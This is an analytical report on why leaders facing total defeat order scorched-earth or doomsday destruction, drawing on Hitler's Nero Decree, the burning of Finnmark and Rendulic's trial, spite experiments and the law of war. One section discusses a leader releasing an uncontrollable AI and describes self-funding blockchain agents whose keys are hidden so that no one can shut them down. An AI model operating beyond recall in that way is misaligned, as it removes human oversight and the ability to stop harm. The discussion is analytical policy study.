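# Scorched-earth and doomsday orders by leaders facing total defeat

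## What scorched-earth and doomsday orders are

On 19 March 1945, with American troops already across the Rhine, Adolf Hitler ordered his military commanders and regional party leaders to destroy every transport, communications, industrial and supply installation in Germany that the enemy might use. The order, available in English as *Hitler's "Scorched Earth" Decree (Nero Decree)* (1945), came too late to change the result of the war, and Germans would need much of what it listed to live on afterwards.

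Leaders give orders of this kind when they face total defeat, meaning the loss of both the war and the regime, and usually of their own power, freedom or life as well. Most wars end short of that. A government that gives up a border province and pays an indemnity but stays in office still has a future to protect, and so a reason to leave its own power stations standing. Total defeat removes that reason, at least for the leader.

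Scorched earth means destroying territory, stocks or installations that one is about to lose. Historians also use the phrase for an advancing army that burns the country it passes through, but a leader facing total defeat is nearly always on the retreating side. A scorched-earth action can be as small as a rearguard blowing up one bridge and driving off the cattle, and its effects may be hardly noticeable a year later.

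A doomsday order, whether given at the time or prepared in advance, calls for destruction so wide that it also ruins the leader's own people. Hitler's decree was a scorched-earth order that would have come close to being a doomsday order for Germany if his subordinates had carried it out in full. A nuclear launch certain to bring nuclear retaliation would be a doomsday order but not scorched earth, because the launching state would not be destroying its own installations.

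### A state's defeat and a leader's fate

Surrender can be worse for leaders than for the soldiers they command. In July 1945, the United States, Britain and China demanded Japan's surrender in the Potsdam Declaration. In the text published by The American Presidency Project, the Allies say they do not want the Japanese "enslaved as a race or destroyed as [a] nation", but they promise "stern justice" to all war criminals. They also let Japan keep its main islands and allow its disarmed soldiers to go home. A minister who had helped run the war therefore had more reason to fear these terms than a conscript did, because he might be put on trial.

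In Germany, the population outlasted its leader, army and regime. Hitler killed himself on 30 April 1945, the armed forces surrendered on 8 May, and the four Allied powers took supreme authority over the country on 5 June. The people living under occupation still needed the bridges, mines and waterworks.

A lost war can therefore end the leader's career or life, the regime, or the nation as a functioning society, but not necessarily all of them. A leader who expects to lose office and life whatever he does has nothing more to lose personally by ruining the nation. He may still care about the nation, but he may also be willing to give an order that almost nobody else in the country would choose.

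Defeat also threatens some leaders more than others. *Peace at What Price?* (2015) examines why some leaders stay in wars they are unlikely to win. It reports that culpable leaders, meaning those whom others can credibly link to the decision to enter a war, are significantly more likely to be punished at home if they fail to win it. A successor who inherited the war should therefore find it easier to stop.

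Some leaders refuse to separate their own fate from the nation's. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, wrote to him on 29 March 1945 to protest against the destruction. Speer recalled that Hitler had once thought it the leadership's task, in a lost war, to preserve the nation from a "heroic end". Now, Speer wrote, Hitler held that "if the war is lost the nation will also be lost". A leader who believes this sees no separate national interest to weigh. In some wars the belief would be correct, because the enemy intends to exterminate the population, and an order of last resort then sacrifices much less. Whether a given war is one of them depends on the enemy's terms and conduct, and the leader's own account of these is unreliable.

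### Four purposes

The most familiar purpose of such an order is to deny the enemy resources, as when a retreating army burns its fuel depot so that the enemy's tanks cannot fill up there. Denial works only through the destruction itself, so threatening it beforehand adds little, and keeping it secret may even help. Denial makes sense only for things the enemy can use, and only while there is still fighting in which to use them.

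A leader can also use destruction to get better peace terms. Suppose a government has mined its own oil terminals. It may offer to leave them intact if the victor lets the ruler go into exile, or it may blow up one terminal to show that it is serious about the rest. The leader loses this leverage once everything is destroyed. The method works only if the enemy wants the terminals in working order and the leader will stop the destruction once he gets his terms.

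Carrying out a deterrent threat after it has failed is stranger. A nuclear-armed state might warn that it will fire on the enemy's cities if enemy troops enter its capital. The troops enter, and the order to fire goes out. The warning was meant to keep the troops out, so it is hard to see what the leader gains by firing once they are in. Either he arranged beforehand for the weapons to be fired without anyone having to decide, or he has some other motive.

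When a leader wants revenge, the harm is itself the aim. Vindictive destruction is destruction meant to hurt or punish, with no military gain that could justify it. A ruler who floods a city because its people welcomed the invader has achieved his aim once the city is flooded, even if the flood has no effect on the fighting or the negotiations. The victims may be the enemy, bystanders or the leader's own people, if he blames them for the defeat. An enemy has little to offer a leader who wants revenge, except perhaps sparing his life.

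A single order can serve several of these purposes, partly because the same physical act can achieve more than one. Destroying a power station shuts down both the enemy's repair shops and the local hospital. People along the chain of command may also want different things from the order. Hitler's decree justified the destruction only as denial, telling commanders to weaken the enemy's fighting power by destroying whatever he could use "either now or later". Yet Speer wrote in his letter that, on the evening before the decree, Hitler had told him there was no need to spare even the basis of a primitive existence, since the nation had proved the weaker and its best members were dead. This is one man's account, and Speer qualified it with "unless I have misunderstood you". If it is accurate, the officers who received the decree had an order for denial, while Hitler wanted something much closer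 to revenge.

The purpose of an order can also change while the preparations stay the same. Engineers may lay charges under a refinery in spring to give their government something to bargain with, and a ruler may set them off in autumn because the talks have failed and he is bitter. The wording of an order is therefore little guide to its purpose, and telling denial from revenge requires examining what the order would destroy and when.

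### Gambling for resurrection

A leader can pursue any of the four purposes without believing that he can still win, whereas gambling for resurrection requires something like that belief. A leader who gambles for resurrection takes a risky action with poor odds because only its success would save him.

Downs and Rocke (1994), in *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection*, treated the problem as one of how citizens can control a head of state who is supposed to serve them but knows far more than they do about a foreign intervention. Goemans and Fey (2008), in *Risky but Rational*, showed that unequal knowledge isn't necessary. In their model, everyone has the same information, and leaders still gamble because their hold on office depends on how the war turns out.

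Goemans and Fey's historical case is Germany in the winter of 1916–17. German leaders began unrestricted submarine warfare, in which U-boats sank merchant ships without warning, although they knew this would probably bring the United States into the war. Goemans and Fey argue that the leaders took this gamble because they were desperate for a "sufficient peace" and Britain was unwilling to offer terms that might have made it unnecessary.

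In the model, a gamble has the same average outcome as the leader already expects, but a wider spread of possible outcomes. As a simplified example, let 0 be complete loss and 1 be complete victory, and suppose a leader expects 0.3 but needs 0.6 to stay in office. A plan that yields 0.6 half the time and 0 the other half still averages 0.3. It may be no better for the country as a whole, but it raises the leader's chance of staying in office from zero to one in two.

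Vindictive destruction offers no such chance of a better outcome. Wrecking the waterworks pushes the country from 0.3 towards 0 without changing the leader's chance. Denial may slow the enemy, and a bargain may soften the settlement, but neither depends on reversing the course of the war.

The boundary is least clear around bargaining, since the German leaders of 1917 also wanted an acceptable peace. They hoped that the U-boats would change the course of the war and lead to better terms, whereas a ruler who offers to hand over his oil terminals intact in exchange for exile has accepted defeat and is negotiating its terms. A leader can also move from gambling to destruction as his options run out. Hitler's Ardennes offensive in December 1944 was a gamble with a remote but conceivable chance of success, but by the following March he had hardly any chance left.

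### Uncontrollable AI and what releasing it means

A leader facing total defeat might one day have an uncontrollable AI available as well as explosives and missiles. An uncontrollable AI is a system that, once released, nobody can reliably direct, permanently stop or recall, including whoever released it.

The usual term in AI policy, "loss of control", has no settled meaning. In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) compared the definitions in use and found that they differ on, among other things, whether people could regain control afterwards. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), refers to "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" and leaves open whether they could regain it. The *International AI Safety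 Report 2026* (2026) is stricter, describing scenarios in which regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. The stricter sense is the relevant one for a doomsday order, because releasing a system that the authorities can find and shut down within the week would be a bad incident but little more.

An uncontrollable system is not necessarily destructive. Stix and colleagues rate scenarios separately on severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). A system could be almost impossible to remove but only trade cryptocurrency. In "bounded" loss of control, the damage is great but people can contain it, with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible; their example is human extinction. A leader who wanted destruction would need a system in the range from bounded to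 strict, and he probably could not tell beforehand where in that range his own would fall.

In this report, releasing an uncontrollable AI means giving up any way to stop it. The leader lets the system run on computers outside his command, with resources of its own, and keeps no password, key or switch that would let him reverse the decision. Technology companies use "release" more broadly. A company that releases a chatbot normally keeps the model on servers it controls and can withdraw it quickly. If a company publishes a model's weights, the numerical parameters that make it work, anyone can download them and the company cannot recall the copies, but each copy still runs on a machine that somebody can unplug.

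People can already deliberately give up the ability to switch off an AI agent, using technology on sale today. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026) describes agents that run on blockchains, which are shared ledgers kept by many independent computers with no central operator. Each agent holds its own digital wallet, earns money by trading or selling services, and spends it on the computing that keeps it running. Sealed hardware generates the agent's cryptographic keys and hides them from everyone, including the person who deployed it, so that person cannot inspect the agent or sign in its place. Spore.fun, a project launched in 2024, runs agents of this type, which issue tokens to fund themselves and create successor agents. Most of the paper is deliberate speculation about the 2030s. Today's agents are minor traders, far from a doomsday device, and they freeze when their money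 runs out, though anyone can revive them by topping up the wallet.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a survey of research needs, notes that people could cause a loss of control over AI by deliberately releasing highly agentic systems, which plan and act towards goals with little supervision. It judges that current AI capabilities are still insufficient for a loss of control, but that evidence for several of the abilities this would require is growing.

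No leader is known to have released an uncontrollable AI. Any account of how a leader facing total defeat would weigh that choice must therefore rely on cases in which leaders had fire, explosives or nuclear weapons. The comparison is imperfect because a general with demolition charges can decide which bridges to spare, while someone who releases an uncontrollable AI chooses neither the target nor the extent of the damage. Such a release is poorly suited to denial, which depends on destroying particular things before the enemy reaches them, but somewhat better suited to revenge.

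## Why a leader might prefer destruction to defeat

A leader who has lost a war might ruin his own country because he fears for his life, cannot imagine the nation going on without him, wants to avoid the disgrace of surrender, thinks his people deserve to perish, or hates the victor. Most of the statistical research concerns the first motive. Scholars can usually establish whether a fallen ruler retired, went to prison or was executed, but rarely what he felt.

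### What happens to leaders who lose

Political scientists long assumed that leaders choose policies to stay in office. Goemans (2008), in *Which Way Out?*, argued that how a leader loses office matters as much as whether he loses it. In his data, only about 8% of leaders who left under their country's own rules suffered exile, jail or death, compared with 80% of those who lost office irregularly, typically in a coup. Goemans's explanation is that a deposed leader may rally his supporters and return, so the people who overthrew him want him locked up, abroad or dead.

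Defeat makes a coup more attractive. A beaten army often faces reorganisation, which threatens its officers' careers, and the victor may insist on limits to the defeated country's forces. The officers can try to prevent both by seizing power. Defeat also makes the leader look incompetent, so plotters can expect more people to join them. Goemans found that international conflict barely affects a leader's risk of regular removal but significantly affects the risk of irregular removal, such as by a coup.

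The 8% and 80% figures cover departures from office in general, not only those that followed a lost war. Countries where coups happen may also treat fallen leaders harshly for other reasons. Exile counts as punishment here, although a leader has much less to fear from comfortable exile than from execution.

Goemans (2000), in *Fighting for Survival*, compared democracies, dictatorships and mixed regimes, which combine features of the two. Only leaders of mixed regimes were likely to lose power and suffer further punishment whether they lost the war moderately or disastrously. A leader who would go to prison whether he gave up two provinces or lost the whole country gains nothing personally by stopping early, so he may as well keep fighting in the hope of a reversal. Goemans found that wars with losing mixed regimes last longer than other wars and kill more soldiers on both sides.

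In *War and Punishment*, Goemans (2000) examined how governments in the First World War weighed the costs of fighting against domestic politics and their leaders' own fates. He concluded that German and Russian leaders kept fighting a war they knew they were losing because of what they expected to happen to them after they fell, and that the chance of losing office could not by itself explain their decisions.

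Later researchers have questioned whether leaders should be sorted by regime type. In *The Decider's Dilemma*, Croco (2011) sorted them by culpability for the war, as *Peace at What Price?* later did at book length. She also counted a leader who came to power during the war as culpable if he had political ties to a culpable predecessor. A successor from the same political camp therefore faces the same danger as his predecessor, while one from the opposition can sign a bad peace more safely.

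Culpability matters less if nobody can remove the leader. *War outcomes and leader tenure* finds that the result of a war affects how long culpable leaders stay in power in democracies and in non-democracies whose institutions leave the leader vulnerable. It finds no such effect for autocrats who are hard to remove, whether or not they are culpable. Saddam Hussein, for example, lost Kuwait in 1991 but ruled Iraq for another twelve years. A ruler this secure can survive an ordinary defeat, so he has reason to stop fighting before the enemy reaches his capital. Conquest is the main danger to him, because foreigners whom his secret police cannot control would then decide his fate.

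There is a similar connection between responsibility and stubbornness in civil wars. *Leader Incentives and Civil War Outcomes* (2015) reports that leaders responsible for a civil war are 69% less likely than others to make concessions to end it, and 315% more likely (about four times as likely) to end up with an extreme outcome. The process of negotiating a compromise itself makes these leaders more vulnerable. Outside mediators may therefore make no progress until another leader takes over.

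### Why fear does not explain ruin

Personal danger can explain why a leader fights on, but it does not by itself explain why he would blow up his own country's waterworks. If he expects to hang either way, destroying them will not save him. It may even make his position worse by adding to the charges against him and giving his own officers a reason to arrest him. Even if he has nothing more to lose, he needs some other reason to give the order.

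A leader who fights on can ruin a country without wanting to. Francisco Solano López led Paraguay into a war against Brazil and Argentina in the 1860s. As the defeats mounted, he became more willing to negotiate, but the Brazilians refused because they believed he was a tyrant with unlimited ambitions. The war went on until Brazilian troops killed him in 1870. By then, battle, hunger and disease had destroyed a large part of Paraguay's population. López was a brutal ruler, but he did not need to want Paraguay's ruin to cause it, so the scale of a country's destruction is weak evidence of what its leader wanted.

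An offer of safety is a better test of a leader's motive. If he calls off the demolitions once he has a guaranteed refuge abroad, he was probably acting out of fear or using them to bargain for his life. If he trusts the offer but refuses it and goes ahead, he must have some other motive. However, a leader who expects his hosts to hand him over within a year will also refuse, and outside observers can't tell the two refusals apart.

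### Motives beyond fear

A leader who sees no difference between the nation's fate and his own, as Hitler did by Speer's account, has no reason to save power stations for another government. The best evidence for this motive is what the leader said and did before defeat was close, since late in a war he may talk of a shared fate only to keep soldiers fighting. Historians can check whether he ever made serious plans for the country after his death, and how he reacted to officials who did. If the war is plainly lost and he treats a minister's plan for next year's harvest as treason, he probably cannot imagine the nation without him.

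A leader motivated by honour, who cares how later generations will remember him, has reason to seek a heroic defeat but little reason to wreck his country's hospitals, which would blacken his name among the people he hopes will honour it. In October 1918, when Germany was already seeking an armistice, its naval command planned a final sortie against the British fleet, largely to save the navy's honour. The sailors refused to go, and their mutiny helped to bring down the monarchy. The sortie would have wasted thousands of lives in battle, but it was not an attempt to destroy Germany. Signs of this motive include political testaments, staged final scenes and an interest in who will survive to tell the story. The motive can still lead a leader to destroy his country if he thinks later generations will admire a people who died rather than submit.

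The belief that the nation deserves to perish is rarer and harder to prove. Speer attributed something like it to Hitler as well. A leader who holds this belief has reason to destroy what his own people need to live, even if the enemy has no use for it, and to forbid evacuations even when he would lose nothing by allowing them. Bitter remarks are weaker evidence than such orders, because an exhausted leader may make them one evening and sign sensible orders the next morning. Witnesses who report the remarks may also have reason to make the leader sound worse and themselves better.

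Hatred of the victor shows in how a leader uses his remaining weapons. If hatred drives him, he will fire his last missiles at the enemy's cities even when his own front line needs them, and he will lose interest in destruction that hurts only his own people. He may also accept worse terms for himself if they are worse for the enemy too.

These motives often occur together, and a leader may not know himself which one moves him, but they do make different predictions about targets.

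### Spite in the laboratory

Economists have tested whether ordinary people will pay to make someone else worse off. In the best-known test, the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the offer is rejected, both get nothing. A player who cared only about money would accept any positive amount, yet in many experiments people have turned down offers of a fifth of the sum or less. They may be punishing unfairness, though, rather than acting out of pure spite.

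"Money burning" experiments come closer to testing spite. Zizzo and Oswald (2001), in *Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others' Incomes?*, put 116 people, mostly students, into groups of four. The players first earned money over ten rounds of betting. Two players in each group had an openly arbitrary advantage. They had 130 units of the experimental currency to bet with in each round, while the others had 100, and they later received a gift of 500 more. By the end of this stage, the favoured players held about £11 on average and the others about £6.

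Each player could then destroy any other player's money by giving up some of his own, from 2p to 25p per pound destroyed, depending on the session. Nobody could steal, so destroying money never made a player richer. Screens separated the players, their choices were anonymous and they made the final decision only once, so they could not use it to build a reputation for toughness.

In the main sessions at Warwick University, 62.5% of the players paid to destroy other people's money, and the average player lost 48.7% of their earnings. The results hardly changed when Zizzo and Oswald left out players who seemed to have misunderstood the rules. The researchers had expected a price of 25p in the pound to stop most of the destruction, but it did not.

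Most players burned the richest group member's money at least as heavily as the second richest's, and the second richest's at least as heavily as the third's. The disadvantaged players also distinguished between money the others had won and gifts they hadn't earned. The favoured players seem to have burned others' money partly because they expected the others to burn theirs.

In *Fear the Evil Eye*, Zizzo reports a version in which all the players made choices but only one player's choice, picked at random, took effect, so that player could not face retaliation. Almost 50% of players still burned, destroying about 23% of the other players' earnings. Both figures are lower than in the other experiment, which suggests that fear of retaliation explains some, but not all, of the burning.

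The first experiment unintentionally put some players in roughly the position of a leader with nothing left to lose. The rules reset any negative balance to zero, so a player who expected the others to wipe him out could burn for free. Zizzo and Oswald checked whether this had distorted their results and found that about 26% of the burners at Warwick ended up bankrupt, compared with 27.5% of those who did not burn. Bankrupt burners destroyed 1,394 units on average and the other burners 1,241, but the difference was not statistically significant. Having nothing left to lose does not seem to have made people noticeably more destructive, although the players could only guess beforehand whether they would be ruined.

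These results apply poorly to heads of state. The stakes were a few pounds, and the worst anyone could do was leave a stranger with only the £3 show-up fee. The burners were mostly reducing an unfair gap by destroying other players' money, whereas a defeated ruler who floods his own coalfields makes his people poorer still. The players also acted alone at a keyboard, while a leader needs engineers and officers to carry out his order, and they have time to think about it.

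Destruction is easier for a leader than it was for the players, who had to spend their own money to burn other people's, because a ruler mostly sacrifices other people's homes and lives. The experiments do show that a taste for harming others is common enough among ordinary people that a rare mental illness isn't needed to explain it in a ruler. They did not measure how strong that taste would be in a leader facing total defeat.

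### A simple model

A little algebra shows how strong such a taste would have to be. Let N be the welfare of the leader's own nation and E the welfare of the enemy, both starting at 1. Let a be the weight the leader puts on his own nation's welfare and h the weight he puts on harming the enemy. He then values any outcome at

aN − hE.

If he surrenders and destroys nothing, the outcome is worth a − h to him. The numbers that follow are invented and only show how the comparison works.

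Suppose a leader puts weight a on his own nation's welfare and weight h on reducing the enemy's, and that surrender would leave both nations' welfare at 1. Surrender is then worth a − h to him, while an act of destruction that cuts his own nation's welfare to 0.2 and the enemy's to 0.5 is worth 0.2a − 0.5h. Compared with surrender, he loses 0.8a through the damage to his own nation and gains 0.5h through the damage to the enemy, so he prefers destruction when h is above 1.6a. He has to care over 1.6 times as much about hurting the enemy as about his own people. That is an extreme attitude, but one can imagine a leader holding it after years of bombing.

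Now suppose the same act still cuts his own nation to 0.2 but leaves the enemy at 0.98. The gain shrinks to 0.02h, so h must exceed 40a. A leader who puts any ordinary value on his own people would need extreme hatred to choose this. Hatred of the enemy therefore cannot explain destruction that falls almost wholly on the leader's own people, unless he has almost stopped caring about them. If a is close to zero, even mild hatred is enough, and we then have to explain why a fell so low.

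In general, for a leader to prefer destruction, h divided by a must be greater than the nation's loss divided by the enemy's loss. This ratio of losses works like the price in the burning experiments. The highest price tested was 25p for each pound destroyed, so even then a player only needed h above 0.25a to burn. The experiments found plenty of spite at low prices, but the two invented cases correspond to prices of £1.60 and £40, far above any that were tested.

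In this model, fear for his own life doesn't affect the choice of a leader who expects to die either way, because a term for his survival would be the same on both sides of the comparison and cancel out. A leader who thinks his nation deserves to perish has a negative value of a, so he prefers destruction even if the enemy doesn't suffer. To include honour, the model would need an extra term for the value a leader places on refusing to surrender, whatever the effect on either nation.

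The leader's beliefs about the peace matter too. If he thinks occupation would reduce his nation to 0.3 anyway, destruction lowers that by only another 0.1. The thresholds then fall from 1.6a to 0.2a in the first case and from 40a to 5a in the second. A leader with fairly normal feelings might choose destruction because he is wrong about what the victor will do. To judge his motives, a historian needs to know what terms he expected and whether anyone around him could have corrected him.

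The model leaves out a lot. It treats each nation as a single quantity and assumes the leader knows what his order will do. The second assumption becomes doubtful with a weapon such as an uncontrollable AI.

### How common such orders are

Most leaders who lose wars surrender, flee or lose their jobs rather than order widespread destruction. Napoleon abdicated twice. Wilhelm II crossed into the Netherlands in November 1918 and lived there until 1941. Leopoldo Galtieri, who had sent Argentine troops to seize the Falkland Islands in 1982, fell from power within days of their surrender.

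A leader's brutality does not reliably predict this choice either. Idi Amin, the dictator of Uganda, invaded Tanzania in 1978, and Goemans cites contemporaries who thought he did so mainly to deal with a threat from his own army. Tanzanian troops later found the bodies of 120 Ugandan soldiers in the bush. Their commanders concluded that these were executed mutineers, dumped there to look like battle casualties. When the Tanzanians closed in on his capital the following year, Amin fled, and he spent the rest of his life in exile. He had shown very little regard for Ugandan lives, but he still chose to save himself rather than destroy the country.

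National destruction orders are hard to count reliably. The figures on leaders' fates cover what others did to leaders after they fell, not what the leaders ordered in their last weeks. The famous cases are a selected sample, because they became famous for a shocking order. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that 200 leaders faced total defeat, that 100 of them were exceptionally vain, and that five of the vain ones ordered national destruction. A historian who studied only those five would find vanity every time and might take it for a reliable warning sign, even though the other 95 vain leaders gave no such order.

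The record also has gaps. Some leaders must have considered such an order and dropped it, or given it by telephone to an officer who ignored it and kept quiet, and most of these cases leave no documents. Other leaders had no explosives, missiles or obedient engineer corps, so we can't tell what they would have done with them.

Colleagues who can remove a failing leader often do so well before the enemy reaches the capital. The leaders still in office at the very end are therefore disproportionately those whom nobody at home could remove, and who had refused or never been offered an acceptable way out. Destruction orders may be considerably more common among them than among defeated leaders as a whole.

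## Telling military denial from revenge

Historians can seldom be certain why a defeated leader ordered destruction, but they can usually work out whether it might have slowed the enemy. Whether destruction slows an advancing army depends on what the army needs and how soon.

### How denial works

A moving army needs food and either fodder or fuel every day, which it must find locally or bring up from the rear. A horse eats roughly 10 kg of fodder a day, so an army with 40,000 horses needs about 400 tonnes daily, more than its wagons can haul over long distances. If the retreating side has emptied the barns, the attacker must slow down, scatter his men to forage, or lose his horses. A motorised army depends less on barns and more on bridges and railways. If a railway bridge is destroyed, supplies pile up at the last working station, and the advance stalls once lorries can't cover the gap.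 In a hard winter, troops also need houses to sleep in.

Military denial only delays the enemy, who will eventually rebuild a demolished bridge. The retreating side has to use explosives and engineers and ruin land it may want back, so denial makes sense only if that side has a use for the delay.

Russia had a military reason to destroy supplies in 1812. Napoleon crossed the river Niemen on 24 June, and the Russian armies retreated before him, burning or carting away stores, though less systematically than is often believed. He entered Moscow on 14 September. Fires then destroyed about three-quarters of the city. Historians still argue over who lit them, but the governor had sent away the fire pumps. Napoleon left on 19 October, having gained nothing by staying. Charles Joseph Minard, a French engineer who charted the campaign in 1869, put the army at 422,000 men at the Niemen, 100,000 at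 Moscow and 10,000 on its return. By his count, most of the losses came before the retreat and the worst of the cold. Burned stores account for only part of them, since typhus, heat, desertion and the garrisons left along the road also shrank the army. Meanwhile, the Russians were raising new troops.

In 1917 the German army made a planned withdrawal to the Hindenburg Line, code-named Operation Alberich. Demolition began on 9 February, and the main withdrawal ran from 16 to 20 March. The new line was about 40 km shorter, which freed 13 or 14 divisions, and the withdrawal removed part of the bulge that the French had planned to attack that spring. Before they left, German troops blew up houses, roads and railways, fouled wells, cut down fruit trees and deported more than 100,000 French civilians. The Allies had to rebuild roads before they could bring up heavy guns, but the withdrawal would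 have freed the German divisions even without the destruction. Crown Prince Rupprecht of Bavaria, who commanded the army group, objected to the scale of the devastation and considered resigning.

In 1941 the Soviets moved resources out of the Germans' reach as well as burning them. On 3 July, eleven days after the German invasion, Stalin told his people by radio to leave the enemy no engine, wagon or grain. By the end of November, Soviet officials had moved about 1,500 large factories east. Removal is the best form of denial, since the enemy gets nothing and the owner keeps the machines. The Germans captured too few Soviet locomotives to run the railways, so they had to convert the track to their own gauge. Soviet engineers also flooded coal mines in the Donbas, so the Germans had to send coal east.

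Other Soviet measures did far more harm. On 18 August, Soviet security troops blew up the Dnieper dam at Zaporizhzhia, and the flood drowned civilians and Soviet soldiers. Historians still dispute how many died. In November, Stalin ordered his forces to burn villages up to 60 km behind the German front, and 20 to 30 km on either side of the roads, to drive German soldiers out into the cold. The order had a clear military logic, because the battle for Moscow was undecided and the Germans had little winter clothing. It also left Soviet peasants without shelter in freezing weather.

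### What the law allows

Article 23(g) of the 1907 Hague Regulations, the oldest treaty rule still in use, forbids an army to destroy or seize the enemy's property unless the "necessities of war" imperatively demand it. The Lieber Institute (2024), a law-of-war centre at the US military academy at West Point, argues that the article covers property under the control of the side destroying it, while separate rules on attacks cover property that the other side holds. On that view, a retreating army that burns a village it occupies must satisfy Article 23(g), but if it shells the village a week later, when the enemy holds it, it must satisfy the rules on attacks. Power stations that belong to a government or its own citizens are not enemy property, so the article did not protect Germans from Hitler's Nero Decree.

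Lawyers disagree about how much the word "imperatively" adds. The Lieber Institute's *Article 23(g) Imperative Military Necessity Imposes No Higher Standard* (2025) argues that the word is rhetorical and that ordinary military necessity is enough. A chamber of the International Criminal Court, quoted by the Case Matrix Network, interpreted similar wording in the court's statute more strictly, so that necessity can justify destruction only where the person responsible has "no other option". If a commander burns a village when mining the road would have delayed the enemy almost as long, he might be able to defend himself under the first reading, but hardly under the second.

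Article 54 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, bans starving civilians as a method of warfare. It also forbids depriving the population or the enemy of sustenance, for any motive, by destroying crops, livestock, waterworks and other things civilians need to survive. One main exception covers supplies that feed only the enemy's soldiers. The other allows a state defending its national territory against invasion to use scorched earth, but only in parts of that territory it still controls and only if imperative military necessity requires it.

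If the protocol had existed in 1941, Stalin could have invoked the exception for grain that his officials burned ahead of the Germans, but not for anything destroyed behind the German lines. The Germans in France in 1917 could not have invoked it, because they were on foreign soil. The exception lifts only the ban on destroying these things, so starving civilians as a method of warfare remains forbidden.

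Articles 35 and 55 of the same protocol prohibit methods of warfare that are intended, or may be expected, to cause "widespread, long-term and severe" damage to the natural environment. Article 55 also bans attacking the environment in reprisal. Neither article makes an exception for military necessity or for a state's own territory. The threshold is very high, though, because damage must meet all three conditions and many negotiators understood "long-term" to mean decades. Experts still disagree about whether Iraq's burning of Kuwait's oil wells in 1991 would have met that threshold.

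### The burning of Finnmark

The 1977 rules did not yet exist when German troops burned Finnmark, Norway's northernmost province, in the winter of 1944–45. Finland had left the war in September 1944, and General Lothar Rendulic had to withdraw the German 20th Mountain Army from Finland into Norway. According to legal scholar Nobuo Hayashi's *Honest Errors, the Rendulic Rule, and Modern Combat Decision-Making* (Lieber Institute, 2023), Soviet troops crossed into Norway on 18 October, reached the port of Kirkenes on 25 October and then took up defensive positions near the river Tana.

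On 28 October, Hitler ordered the forced evacuation of everyone east of the Lyngen fjord and the burning of all their homes. Alfred Jodl, Hitler's chief of operations, signed the teletype, which is reproduced in the International Military Tribunal's *Evidentiary Documents* (1945). Jodl gave a military reason: without houses and local guides, strong Russian forces could not follow the German withdrawal that winter. He also wrote that Allied bombing had brought Germans a thousand times more misery. Rendulic passed on the order the next day. His version, translated in Holtsmark and Åselius's *Occupied Norway 1940–1945* (2024), kept the military reason, the complaint about bombing and the instruction that pity for civilians was "out of place".

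His troops then burned or blew up 12,000 houses, 150 schools, 21 hospitals and nursing homes, 350 bridges and 118 power plants in Finnmark and northern Troms, according to Norsk Folkemuseum's *Scorched earth*. The evacuation order covered more than 70,000 people.

American judges at Nuremberg tried Rendulic and other generals in 1947–48 in the Hostages Case, where most of the charges concerned the shooting of hostages in south-eastern Europe. His lawyers argued that the destruction was military denial suited to the Arctic. According to the Nuremberg Trials Project's *Transcript for NMT 7* (1948), they said that the main road had only a few bridges over small rivers, which the Russians could have repaired quickly, and that only the loss of shelter would make a winter pursuit by large forces too dangerous. They also cited the risk of a landing from the sea and said that the positions at Lyngen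 would not be ready before late spring.

The prosecutors replied that the Germans had destroyed everything up to 40 miles on either side of the one highway and had continued until the surrender. They also cited Ferdinand Jodl, Alfred's brother, who had commanded a corps under Rendulic. By their account in the Nuremberg Trials Project transcript, he had testified that he would resign rather than carry out such a plainly unnecessary order again. But they overstated their case when they told the judges that none of Rendulic's troops had seen a Russian for over a week when he gave the order. Kirkenes had fallen only four days earlier, and a witness in another Nuremberg Trials Project record dated the last contact between German and Soviet forces to 6 November.

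The judges acquitted Rendulic on this charge. The United Nations War Crimes Commission's *The Hostages Trial* (1949) gives their reasoning. They accepted that, in retrospect, the facts could well support the view that the destruction was not militarily necessary. But they held that they had to judge the situation as it appeared to him at the time, with a strong enemy behind him, several possible routes of pursuit and poor reconnaissance. On that basis he "could honestly conclude" that the destruction was urgently necessary, so he had made a mistake but committed no crime. He still received a twenty-year sentence for crimes in Yugoslavia.

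These judges were generally strict about necessity. In the same judgment they rejected the German doctrine that necessity overrides the laws of war, and held that armies must obey the rules even if that means losing a battle "or even a war". They also required a reasonable connection between destroying property and overcoming the enemy's forces. Facing total defeat therefore gives a leader no extra licence.

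### Belief and reasonableness

If honest belief is enough to excuse a commander, those who don't check the facts are safer from conviction than those who do. An officer who never sends out a patrol can go on believing that the enemy is close, and a ruler who hears only from flatterers can sincerely hold many false beliefs. The Rendulic Rule, under which courts should not use hindsight against commanders, is well established, but Hayashi, writing for the Lieber Institute, reports that modern law requires a mistake to be reasonable as well as honest. Yasmin Naqvi, one of the scholars who re-examined the case with him, thinks the 1948 judgment already required both, according to a review of their book, *Honest Errors* (2025). If she is right, the judges chose a sound standard but applied it badly.

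Rendulic also may not have believed what he told the court. The historians in Hayashi's group found that he thought some demolition necessary, but not the burning of the whole region. Josef Terboven, the Nazi commissioner who governed occupied Norway, had pressed for that, fearing that the Norwegian government in exile would return to a liberated north and undermine his rule in the rest of the country. Rendulic came close to admitting this in testimony held by the Nuremberg Trials Project. He said that he had not at first thought it absolutely necessary to move the population, and that Hitler expected the exile government to settle in Finnmark if it was left intact. He also said that "there was no enemy," which was why his order did not open with the enemy's position as regulations required.

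He made that remark, which sounds like a confession, while explaining the layout of a document, and he told the court repeatedly that he expected a pursuit or a landing. Sean Watts, another contributor to the book, thinks the acquittal was justified on the evidence the judges had. In the passage quoted in the review *Honest Errors*, he finds that the prosecution fell well short of proving another motive beyond reasonable doubt. The book's editors, using archives the judges never saw, conclude that Rendulic did not act in honest error. Both conclusions can be right, because a criminal court must acquit when the prosecution leaves a reasonable doubt, while a historian only has to decide which explanation fits the evidence better.

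### Five questions

A test for denial can avoid much of this argument by starting from the act:

1. Could the enemy have used the thing soon?
2. Would a delay have mattered to an outcome that was still open?
3. Was the damage in proportion to the delay?
4. Would disabling the thing temporarily have been enough?
5. What did the people who gave the order write and say about it?

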